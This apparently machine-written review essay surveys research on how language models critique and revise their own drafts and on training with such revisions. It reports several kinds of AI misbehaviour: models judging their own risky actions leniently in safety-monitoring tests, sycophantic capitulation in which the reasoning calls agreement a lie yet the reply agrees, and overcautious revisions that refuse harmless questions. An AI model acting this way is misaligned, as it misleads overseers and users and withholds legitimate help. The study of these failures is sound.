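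The theorem assumes that no single step can amplify a disturbance without limit, that the matrix has only one largest eigenvalue, and that each token's internal state equals the previous token's state plus an update. The last assumption doesn't describe a standard transformer, which adds updates from layer to layer at each token, not from one token to the next.

The proof also assumes the difference it is meant to explain. It treats an error in the model's own output as a disturbance that grows, and an error from outside as a fixed part of the prompt that the model can inspect. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text inserted by the experimenter, and the model processes both in the same way. The proof does not explain why the label on the turn would make one of them a growing disturbance.

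The account of "Wait" has a problem that anyone can check with arithmetic. Petrova and Vejsiu give each correction marker a strength $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 and state that it restores self-correction only if

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$ the threshold is zero, and at $\rho = 1.5$ it is −0.2. So wherever the theory predicts a blind spot, a marker of any strength should remove it, yet "But" is clearly weaker than "Wait". The threshold is positive only when $\rho$ is below 1, where the theory predicts no blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind-spot rates to within 3.2%, but a close fit doesn't fix these gaps in the derivation, so the evidence from training data is a better guide for now.

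### How models rate code they have just written

A review step usually asks the model outright for a judgement, so there is no doubt that it knew it was supposed to check. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate their correctness out of ten. The project's own tests then showed which patches worked. The model gave its rating in the same turn as the patch, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in a user's message.

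They scored the ratings by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the following turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Ten passing and ten failing patches make 100 pairs, so 0.99 corresponds to one pair in the wrong order and 0.89 to eleven.

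The drop in AUROC means that the ratings shifted unevenly, because adding two points to every patch the model had written would have preserved their order and left the AUROC unchanged. Khullar and colleagues found that failing patches gained more than passing ones, so the model was most lenient on the patches a reviewer most needs to object to.

The same model separated its own good and bad patches almost perfectly in a new conversation, so the gap can't be due to the model misunderstanding an issue both when it writes a patch and when it reviews it. But 0.99 is a remarkably high score for judging code without running it, so the failing patches were probably easy to recognise. The gap could be larger or smaller on harder ones.

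Testing a reviewer on a fixed set of examples can miss the bias completely. Developers often test this way because they can reuse the set and already know the right verdicts. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even with the patches placed in Claude's own turn. The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch it was rating. A developer who pastes stored patches into the model's turn would therefore measure 0.99, use that result to choose a passing mark, and then deploy a reviewer that scores 0.89 on its own work. The test has to use drafts that the model has just generated in the same conversation.

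In the study's safety-monitoring tests, too, models generally rated risky actions as less risky when the actions appeared as their own. But when the researchers falsely presented essays as the models' own, seven of ten models judged them more harshly on average, and Gemma 3 27B did so by 2.4 points.

Changing Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget had no consistent effect on the bias, while Tsui found almost no blind spot in reasoning models. These results are compatible because a model can quickly notice an error partway through its reasoning and still grade the finished answer leniently.

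### Confidence in identical answers

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Findings of ACL 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measure what they call *ownership bias*. They put an answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested six open-weight models with three measures of confidence: the probability of the word "true", a percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

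The gap of "up to 26%" in the abstract corresponds to an average of 26.8 percentage points on the seven phrases, converted to numbers. The average gap was 18.1 points for stated percentages and 15.8 for the probability of "true". Some individual models had larger gaps, such as Qwen3 30B, at 46 points on the phrases. GPT-5.2's gaps ranged from 7.6 to 22.2 points, so the bias isn't limited to small or open models. It is also the opposite of sycophancy, which would make a model more confident in the user's answer.

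The researchers asked about all four options in turn, so at least three of every four "own" answers were ones the model would not have picked. Placing an answer in the model's turn was enough to raise confidence in it. However, the prompt for percentages also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not account for the whole gap.

Moving the answers from the model's turn to the user's message improved calibration, but it may not have made the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for a reviewer than having the right average confidence. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% with the answers in the model's turn, and to between 135% and 243% with them in the user's message. Because three quarters of the answers were wrong and confidence was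 far too high, lowering it across the board would improve calibration even if the models were no better at telling which answers were right.

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, AAAI 2025) studied 19 models on judgements with no right answer. One agent chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. A second agent, told of the decision, described the neutral traits, and GPT-4o scored the tone from −5 to 5. Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits neutrally or favourably, and all of them described the rejected candidate's unfavourably. The 284 people who did the same task were also biased, more so than many of the models. A separate test measured how accurately models recalled the features of options they had chosen or rejected. In that test, larger models tended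 to be less biased than smaller ones from the same family.

### When naming the author makes a difference

Telling a model who wrote a draft seems to have had a large effect in one experiment and almost none in another. In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues removed models' attachment to a visible answer by crediting the answer to another model. Khullar and colleagues told models that a patch was their own, told them it was another model's, or did not mention an author, and average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten.

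| Experiment | Where the draft or choice appeared | What the wording varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Above the second message, where the model's reply would stand | Own answer or another model's | Attachment disappeared when credited to another model |
| Khullar and colleagues | In a user's message in a new conversation | Own patch, another model's, or unlabelled | Little difference |
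| Zhuang and colleagues | In a report of an earlier decision | "was chosen" or "was chosen by you" | Gap in tone rose from 3.9 to 5.8 |

The first two experiments tested opposite changes. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the conversation made the answer look like the model's own, and a statement contradicted that. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the conversation made the patch look like someone else's, and only a statement suggested that it was the model's own. The results are compatible because a label can cancel the effect of a draft's position but can't produce the same effect alone. In the latitude experiment, the warning about the other model's unknown accuracy may have helped the label cancel that effect.

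The task probably matters too. A model can look for faults in a patch whoever wrote it, but it can't check a recalled latitude, and there is no right answer to whether a neutral trait is good or bad. A label could sway the judgement more when there is less to check. That would explain why "by you" seemed to affect the job candidates' scores, but the evidence for this effect is weak. Zhuang and colleagues tested the difference between chosen and rejected candidates under each wording, but not the difference between the wordings. Under the first wording, the chosen candidate's score rose by less than its reported standard error.

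None of these studies varied a draft's position in the conversation, its stated author and its actual author together on one task. Until one does, builders can most safely assume that labeling a draft "another model wrote this" won't fully undo the effect of leaving it in the model's own turn. There is better evidence for moving the draft out of that turn.

### Reviewing the draft in a fresh context

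The usual remedy is to open a new conversation, paste in the original request and the draft as user text, and ask for a review. This requires no training or access to the model's internals, but it takes more computation because the model has to read the material again instead of reusing its work from the first conversation.

The benefit was smaller in a direct test than the code ratings would suggest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. The scores are F1, which combines the share of errors the reviewer found with the share of its objections that were right.

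| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, draft only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Separate agent with the context | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

A fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there. All the scores are low. A reviewer that found 28.6% of the errors, and whose objections were correct 28.6% of the time, would miss over 70% of the errors, and over 70% of its objections would be false.

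*Self-Attribution Bias* suggests one reason for the small difference. Models are most lenient towards mistakes they have really made, but Song planted the errors, so this test may understate the benefit of a fresh context. A second reason, from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), is that Song's comparison also changed whether the reviewer could see the original request. A fresh reviewer that sees only the draft can't notice a missing requirement and may object to something the user asked for. Including the request with the draft should avoid this without bringing back the rest of the conversation.

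Some models may gain little from reviewing their own drafts. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that the same self-review instruction helped Codex, OpenAI's coding model, but not Anthropic's Claude. The paper suggests this is because Claude had already done more checking while writing. It also describes reviews that broke working programs, including one in which the reviewer tidied up the code for a delicate boundary case.

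Moving the draft to a user message or a new conversation could make the reviewer too doubtful instead of too lenient. The evidence is reassuring for drafts that nobody has objected to yet. Models in the ownership-bias experiments were still overconfident about answers in the user's message, and GPT-5 rated nearly all passing patches above failing ones in a new conversation. But a good AUROC doesn't show where to set the passing mark. Ratings are lower overall in a new conversation, so a mark chosen for same-turn reviews could reject good drafts.

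The danger is greater once the model has received an objection. In the latitude experiment, seeing its own answer partly protected Gemma 3 12B from over-reacting to opposing advice, and a reviser that reads the draft as someone else's work may lose that protection. Self-review can be risky even when the model is not lenient. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, if the reviser had acted on all of the model's objections to its own correct solutions, accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

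A builder can therefore treat the critic and the reviser differently. The critic should see the draft in a fresh context, where it is less likely to excuse errors. Whether the reviser should also work in a fresh context is an open question, which the builder can settle by giving the same critiques to a reviser in each context and comparing the keep rate and the repair rate. If the reviser in a fresh context repairs more wrong drafts but spoils too many correct ones, the builder can return it to the original conversation and leave the critic in a fresh context.

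## Whether models tell sound criticism from unsound

A model that never changes its answers never abandons a correct one. Lee found this behaviour in OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, which kept every answer, right or wrong, when it had to respond to a challenge without writing anything first. Lee also produced nearly the same behaviour in Qwen3-4B by pushing its internal activations in a direction associated with keeping correct answers. The share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy stayed the same. Both models would get a perfect score if we counted only abandoned correct answers, even though a critic would be almost useless to either.

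A reviser should yield to evidence but not to disagreement alone, so a test has to measure both behaviors. Ma, Zou and colleagues do so in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. *Unsupported yielding* is the share of correct drafts that a model replaces with a wrong answer after a message with no new information. *Rational updating* is the share of wrong drafts that it corrects after a message with relevant evidence.

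A model can switch from a wrong answer to the right one without recognising good evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested models with convincing but fabricated support for both right and wrong answers, so a model that switched to the right answer did so for a bad reason. The paper calls this progressive sycophancy, and it calls a switch from a right answer to a wrong one regressive sycophancy.

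### Pressure and evidence on four open models

Ma and colleagues tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to verify and algebra problems. In the pressure condition, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the evidence condition, the user supplied a reference note, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article or a worked solution. A third condition presented the same note as the user's own view by introducing it with "I think". The table gives average percentages across the four sets of questions.

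| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on a reference note | Updates on the note as user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The models differ most on algebra. Qwen3 8B gave up 3.9% of its correct answers under pressure from a user's wrong guess and fixed 67.3% of its wrong ones when given a worked solution. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 87.1% and fixed 79.8%, so it was about as responsive to a wrong guess as to a full solution.

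On average, all four models updated less when the note appeared as the user's opinion, which is the opposite of sycophancy. Part of the drop may be because an encyclopedia paragraph that begins with "I think" reads oddly. Even so, a critic that relies on a document or a test result should probably quote it rather than restate it as its own view.

These two rates don't show whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one. Every reference note supported the right answer, so a model that accepted anything labelled as a reference would get a perfect score for updating. The pressure messages never included an argument. They were still weak evidence, since a user who names an answer might be right, although the latitude experiment showed how much models can overweight such advice.

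### What happens when developers train for resistance

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. One set of training examples favoured keeping a correct answer under pressure. On EX-FEVER, the claim-verification dataset, training on these examples cut Llama 3.1 8B's yielding by 32.9 percentage points. It also cut updating by 53.7 points when the notes were framed as reference material and by 48.9 points when the same notes were framed as opinion.

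This was one of the worst results. On obscure facts, resistance training cut the model's yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by 9.6 and 11.3 points under the two framings. Across all 16 combinations of four models and four question sets, the training reduced yielding in 12, and the researchers counted a loss of updating in nine of those. These nine include small losses, such as a case where updating rose by 0.1 points under one framing and fell by 3.0 under the other. In the other four cases, all with Qwen3 8B, the training increased yielding.

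Training only on evidence could cause the opposite problem. On algebra, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's updating on reference notes by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7. Joint training, which used both sets of examples, did better. On EX-FEVER, it cut the same model's yielding by 26.4 points and slightly improved its updating. But the two abilities still did not improve together in seven of the 16 cases.

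A model can also be too sceptical before anyone trains it to resist users. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims that two things were associated. The model would score well on a test that contained only invalid claims.

### Whether yielding and updating share a mechanism

Ma and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because the two behaviours use the same parts of the model. They ranked neurons and attention heads by their contribution to each behaviour. On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both behaviours, as were 26 to 35 of the top 50 attention heads. Pressure and evidence also moved the models' activations in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

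Some of this overlap may simply reflect how the model responds to any follow-up message. Both measurements compare a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't, so both include that effect. The researchers show that the overlap is far greater than chance, but a shared response to follow-ups would produce that too. Lee withdrew a similar measurement, a cosine of 0.785, after finding that randomly shuffled labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9.

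Ma and colleagues also tried to steer the two behaviours separately by removing from each direction the part it shared with the other. On misconceptions, ten of the 36 settings then improved updating without increasing yielding, up from five. In the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points and updating rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points. Gemma's best setting didn't use the separation. The researchers call this work preliminary and note that larger commercial models may behave differently.

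Lee's later test suggests that correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones are distinct behaviours when a model has room to reason. Lee trained a simple classifier on the activations of models that had answered wrongly, to predict whether they would correct themselves. When replies were short, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the models would abandon, but it didn't when replies could run to 1,024 tokens.

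The longer limit also changed how models responded to a bare "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On general-knowledge questions with a 96-token limit, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and spoiled 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. However, the model had first answered with a single letter and no working, so the long reply was its first chance to think the question through. A neutral request to do so might have helped just as much. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) gives some independent support for letting models reason, since step-by-step reasoning protected correct answers more than wrong ones.

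### Rival answers with and without reasons

Kim and Khashabi exposed models to bad arguments by having them dispute one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. When a model's first answer was wrong, the rival answer was always right, so accepting it corrected the mistake, while accepting a rival to a correct first answer introduced an error. The model saw the rival answer either as a user's reply or side by side with its own, with a request to choose the more accurate one.

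The table averages their results for eight models released in 2024 and 2025. The last column gives the break-even draft accuracy, assuming a rival disputes every draft.

| How the rival answer appeared | Wrong rivals accepted | Right rivals accepted | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |
| Reply, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 60% |
| Reply, half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 60% |
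| Reply, answer only, formal wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |

The first two rows use the same arguments. Showing them beside the draft reduced acceptance of wrong rivals by 14 points and of right ones by 11. Llama 3.3 70B benefited most, with its acceptance of wrong rivals falling from 80.3% to 43.4%. GPT-4o mini's rose from 26.8% to 35.7%, so builders should test this on the model they plan to use.

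Kim and Khashabi subtract the first rate from the second and treat the difference, 24.6 points for the side-by-side format, as the gain in accuracy. Only about half of the drafts were wrong, so the real gain was about 12 points. If 80% of the drafts had been correct and every draft had been paired with a rival answer, the same rates would have lowered accuracy by 14 points.

Adding reasons made the models more willing to accept a rival answer but not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the formal answer alone, full reasoning doubled the acceptance of right rivals and nearly tripled the acceptance of wrong ones. The quality of the arguments was only loosely linked to which answer won. In 319 disputes, another model graded both arguments out of 25. The rival's argument scored on average 0.9 points higher than the draft's when the rival won and 2.6 points lower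 when it lost, but the gap varied by about seven points from one dispute to the next.

The wording of a challenge mattered more than the reasons given in it. The formal version asked the model to assess the rival answer and take its own earlier analysis into account. The model accepted wrong rival answers more than four times as often when it was told "The answer should be C", which contains no more evidence.

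Newer models also accept wrong answers stated without argument. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason about images on questions each could answer correctly without pressure. After a plain statement of a wrong answer, the models adopted it 57.9% of the time on average, ranging from 30.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 78.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. They adopted wrong answers less often when the user claimed authority (45.1%) or expressed strong confidence (24.0%).

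### Criticising the reasoning without giving a verdict

A critique usually contains a verdict (the draft is wrong) as well as reasons. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* tested these separately on scenarios in which a model has to decide whether a causal claim is justified. GPT-4o saw the scenario and the model's reasoning, but not the right answer, and wrote a critique that might, for example, point out a common cause the model had overlooked. Some versions also told the model that its earlier answer was incorrect.

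The table shows the main results. The net change is an estimate based on GPT-4 Turbo's rates and its first-answer accuracy of 87.5%, assuming every answer received the message.

| Message | GPT-4 Turbo: repaired | GPT-4 Turbo: spoiled | GPT-4 Turbo: net change | GPT-5.2: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | +1.4 | 0.0% |
| Verdict only | 81.8% | 30.6% | −16.6 | 30.0% |
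| Causal critique, no verdict | 55.9% | 0.0% | +7.0 | 0.0% |
| General critique, no verdict | 34.5% | 0.0% | +4.3 | 0.0% |
| Causal critique and verdict | 84.7% | 10.2% | +1.7 | 27.1% |

The verdict did the damage in both models. It also helped GPT-4 Turbo repair many more errors, so leaving it out has a cost.

The samples were small. The first test of false flips used only 20 correct answers per model, yet the paper reports rates of 0.5% and 8.0% for the critique, which 20 cases can't produce. The results in the table come from a follow-up with about 49 correct answers per condition. GPT-5.2 abandoned none of them after "Are you sure?", although it had abandoned 20% in the first test. Zero flips out of 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, and at that rate the gain from the causal critique would fall from 7.0 points to 1.8.

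GPT-5.2's results warrant extra caution. It got about 99% of the scenarios wrong in the follow-up, up from 3.7% two months earlier. That would leave roughly ten correct answers out of 1,360, so it is unclear where the 49 came from.

The experiment also didn't test a plausible but false critique. GPT-4o read the model's working before writing its comments, so it may have found little to object to when the working was sound. The model kept its correct answers after this critic's comments, but a critic that confidently invents a specific error might do more harm.

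### Rechecking the objection against the source

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested true and false corrections on problems that a model can recalculate. In one, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, which comes to $46. A false remark that the pens cost $27 in total leads the model to answer $55. A later session receives a short note about the first one, followed by a correction.

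When the note listed the purchases, the models could judge the correction themselves. Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 nearly always reached the right total when the correction pointed to the real error, and each did so in all 24 trials when it wrongly pointed to a correct item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected a false total every time, even though it was stated confidently.

If the note recorded only the conclusion, asking "Are you sure?" never produced the right total. Even when the user supplied the correct total, Opus accepted it in only 22% of trials and otherwise declined to answer. Declining is reasonable when the model has nothing to check the total against, but it means that a true correction usually fails once the source is gone.

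The notes that listed the purchases left out the old total, so the model was computing a new sum, not revising an earlier one. Correction was harder when Llama 3.1 8B could see the whole conversation, including its own mistake. A vague but true correction worked 42% of the time after one turn that built on the error, and 4% after eight. A correction that identified which subtotal was wrong worked 79% of the time after one such turn and 50% after eight. Criticism is therefore much more effective when it says where the error is, if the model can see its earlier answer.

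A model can have the source and still accept a false correction if it relies on the critic over its own arithmetic. Kwon repeated a false total over four increasingly insistent turns, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted it every time, even though its note still listed the purchases. When the false correction came with fabricated working, Llama rejected it in 27% of trials, compared with 90% for Sonnet and 100% for Opus. The sums were very easy, so even the stronger models might do worse on a long proof.

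Islam and colleagues restored a model's own earlier reasoning instead of the source. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct version it had written without pressure, and asked only for the final answer. The user's false claim stayed in the prompt. The models returned to the right answer in 79.2% of cases on mathematics problems but only 31.4% on pathology images. Some of the recovery may be copying, because the restored reasoning had already led to the right answer. Recovery may be lower on pathology images because those answers depend mostly on how the model reads the image, which leaves few reasoning steps to follow.

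### Objections that continue for many turns

A pipeline with several rounds gives a mistaken critic several chances to persuade the model. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who holds a false belief and never concedes. It answered each of the tested model's replies with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The table shows the percentage of 100 conversations of each type in which the tested model ended up asserting the false belief or the stereotype.

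| Model | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false beliefs include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the model never stated the correct position to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of the verdicts in a sample.

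Models gave in more often over 25 turns than over 5, so testing a reviser with a single challenge can understate how often it gives in. However, most pipelines stop well before 25 rounds, and an ordinary critic doesn't adapt its tactics to make a model give in. With a fixed script of four follow-ups, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in 20% of the time within five turns, compared with 50% against the adaptive user. The user was also wrong in every conversation, so a model that never changed its answer would get the best possible score.

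Flawed logical arguments weakened the models' positions no more often than plain disagreement did (20.0% of turns versus 21.6%). Emotional appeals weakened them on 44.3% of turns.

Tang and colleagues found that in 50% to 89% of the cases where models with readable reasoning gave in, depending on the model and type of question, the reasoning still contained the right position. In one conversation about whether traffic lights use weight sensors, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Islam and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning and answer nearly always gave in together. The findings may differ because of how the two groups classify reasoning that states the correct fact and then settles on agreeing anyway. Tang and colleagues count it as retaining the fact, while Islam and colleagues count it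 as sycophantic.

A pipeline can catch some of these cases by comparing the answer with the reasoning. Chang uses a second model, which isn't shown the right answer, to reject any answer that adopts a user's suggestion when the reasoning contradicts it. The check rejects such an answer even if the suggestion was right, so it will block some useful corrections. It also can't catch cases where the reasoning has shifted to support the false claim.

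### Building the check into the procedure

Telling a reviser to be careful is not a substitute for a check. Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this made little difference when replies were short. The model abandoned 7.3% of its right answers, compared with 7.9% without the instruction, and corrected 14.2% of its wrong ones, compared with 13.4%.

The critic should therefore have to supply something the reviser can test, such as the disputed line of a proof with numbers that break it, an input that makes a program fail, or a quoted passage for a factual claim. The pipeline can discard critiques without such evidence before the reviser sees them, and treat an objection repeated without new evidence as the same objection. A plausible explanation is not enough, because models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment accepted wrong rival answers much more often when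 those answers came with reasons.

The critic can still record a verdict for the pipeline's own use, but by default the reviser should see only the reasons. The better choice depends on the critic's precision, the share of its objections that are sound. In the causal test, adding the verdict led GPT-4 Turbo to correct another 28.8% of its wrong answers, but also to change another 10.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, showing the verdict corrects more answers than it spoils if the critic's precision is above about 26%. For GPT-5.2, the verdict increased the damage without increasing repairs, so showing it would not help at any level of precision.

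Before revising, the reviser should run the proposed test against the original problem, document or code and write out the result. A summary of the earlier work may omit details the reviser needs. The reviser also needs enough tokens to finish its reply. In Lee's experiment, Qwen3-4B abandoned 38.7% of right answers when its replies hit the 1,024-token limit, compared with 12.4% when they were complete, although harder questions probably produced more of the long replies.

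The output format should let the reviser report that the test was inconclusive, in which case the draft stays unchanged or goes to a person. When Kwon required a number in the answer field, with no way to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted the old wrong total in every trial where the purchases were missing. It had declined every time when it could answer in prose.

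## Training models on critiques and revisions

A revision that makes a correct draft wrong affects only one answer in a running pipeline, but if a developer trains a model on that answer, the model may repeat the mistake on every similar question. The cause is then hard to trace because the training example usually omits the objection that prompted the revision.

### The original recipe

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues started with a model that earlier training had made helpful but not harmless. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model to identify what was harmful in its response, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they asked it to remove the harmful content, it wrote a revision advising against hacking.

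The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 requests, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. They fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions from all the rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller improvements.

The critiques may have contributed little. Bai and colleagues also asked models to rewrite their answers without criticising them first, and scored both kinds of revision with a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Critiques raised the harmlessness scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. The researchers kept the critique step partly because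 it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, but an inaccurate critique is a poor guide to why a revision improved.

### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Developers still use this recipe. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model on revised answers. Its critique prompt calls for a list of required changes, and its revision prompt has the reviser improve the answer using only that critique, so the reviser has no way to reject a false criticism.

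*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) keeps the critique in the training data. The model drafts, criticises and revises in a single passage of reasoning. It learns first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several answers and learns to repeat the kind that scores well. Each training prompt comes with a randomly chosen set of principles, so the model has to apply whichever ones it is given.

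Other developers leave out the critique and revision. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) fine-tunes a model on documents that describe the rules, then on answers that a model wrote with access to the rules. A filter removes answers and reasoning that break the rules. A final stage of reinforcement learning uses a judge's score as the reward.

Revisions need filtering because a model fine-tuned on them learns their flaws as well as the intended improvements. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the 2022 method on Llama 3 8B with a simpler second stage. The success rate of attacks fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's score for general conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of ten. Many of the revisions contained repeated emojis, and the finished model sometimes wished the user a great day over and over. A mistake in a revised proof would be much harder to spot than these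 repetitions.

### When every revision counts as an improvement

A developer can also train on pairs, with the revision as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one. This assumes that revisions are better than drafts. If 80 of 100 drafts are correct, and the reviser keeps 90% of the correct drafts correct and fixes 30% of the wrong ones, then revision makes 8 correct drafts wrong and corrects only 6 wrong ones.

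| Draft | Revision | Pairs | Lesson about correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 72 | None |
| Correct | Wrong | 8 | Prefer the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Correct | 6 | Prefer the correct answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 14 | None |

Correctness changed in 14 pairs, and in 8 of them (57%) training favors a wrong answer over a correct one. Training on the other 86 pairs still rewards whatever the revisions have in common, such as greater length or more hedging.

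With draft accuracy $p$, keep rate $k$ and repair rate $r$, the share of changed pairs that teach the wrong lesson is

$$\frac{p(1-k)}{p(1-k) + (1-p)r}$$

Among revisions that change whether an answer is correct, the share that make a correct answer wrong exceeds one half exactly when revision lowers accuracy. If a reviser fixes wrong drafts at three times the rate it spoils correct ones, this share is 25% when half the drafts are correct and 86% when 95% are. A procedure that produced good training data for a weak model can therefore produce bad data for a more accurate successor.

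Over-reaction to criticism lowers the keep rate, which adds harmful flips to the data, while attachment to the draft lowers the repair rate, which removes useful flips. If the repair rate in the example fell to 0.1, there would be 2 useful flips and 8 harmful ones, so 80% of the changed pairs would train the model on harmful changes.

Harmful flips do more damage in training on pairs than in ordinary fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on all 100 revisions learns to copy answers of which 78% are correct, instead of 80%. A model trained on the pairs also learns to avoid the rejected answers, and in eight pairs the rejected answer is correct and the preferred one is wrong.

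Standard corrections for noisy labels don't solve this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that subtracts the expected effect of reversed labels. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is reversed, the formula divides by $1 - 2\epsilon$, so it is undefined when half of them are. Human labellers usually get 5% to 20% of labels wrong. With 57% reversed, the formula would favour the drafts, reversing the six correct labels along with the eight wrong ones.

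*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair as correctly labelled, reversed or tied, depending on how far the model's preference between the two answers has moved from the original model's. The method won 60.5% of comparisons with standard training on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. However, it relies on the preferences of the model being trained, which could share a consistent bias with the reviser that made the pairs.

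A developer who can check the answers can keep the six useful flips as they are and turn the eight harmful ones into good examples by marking the correct draft as the preferred answer. An imperfect judge also helps. If the labels come from a judge that picks the correct answer in 80% of the changed pairs, 20% of those pairs have the wrong label instead of 57%.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* applies a stricter filter, keeping a critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful, since a strong model may fix its answer without the critic's help. To measure the harm from bad critiques, the researchers picked a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused it for other attempts at the same question. With these reused critiques, Phi-4 got at least one of four attempts right on 68.2% of hard science questions, compared with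 74.8% with no critique and 77.3% with the ordinary critiques.

### Revisions without a single right answer

Counting harmful flips requires an answer key, and there is no key for how to decline a request to hack someone's wifi, because many different responses would be acceptable. Bai and colleagues also chose requests that tended to produce harmful drafts, so $p$, interpreted as the share of acceptable drafts, was low. An over-reacting reviser therefore had few good drafts to spoil, which may be why the inaccurate critiques did so little visible damage.

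When the reviser goes too far on such requests, the answer becomes less helpful. In the 2022 experiments, harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell. Some of that fall is desirable, because instructions for hacking count as helpful to the person who asked for them. But a model can also become less helpful on harmless requests.

In an example from Zhang, a user asked who the most effective bank robbers in history were, and the model listed names, starting with John Dillinger. The model's critique identified no offensive content but objected that the question hinted at admiration for criminals. The revision opened with a warning about the seriousness of crime. In the next stage of training, GPT-4o compared two new answers to the question and preferred the one that declined to give any information, even though the answer could be found in any encyclopedia.

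A test of harmlessness revisions needs both harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. Judges should rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, without knowing which answer is the draft. They also shouldn't see the critique, because it might persuade them that the draft was faulty. The nearest equivalent of the keep rate is the share of acceptable drafts whose revisions are no more harmful and no less helpful.

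### When a critic should object

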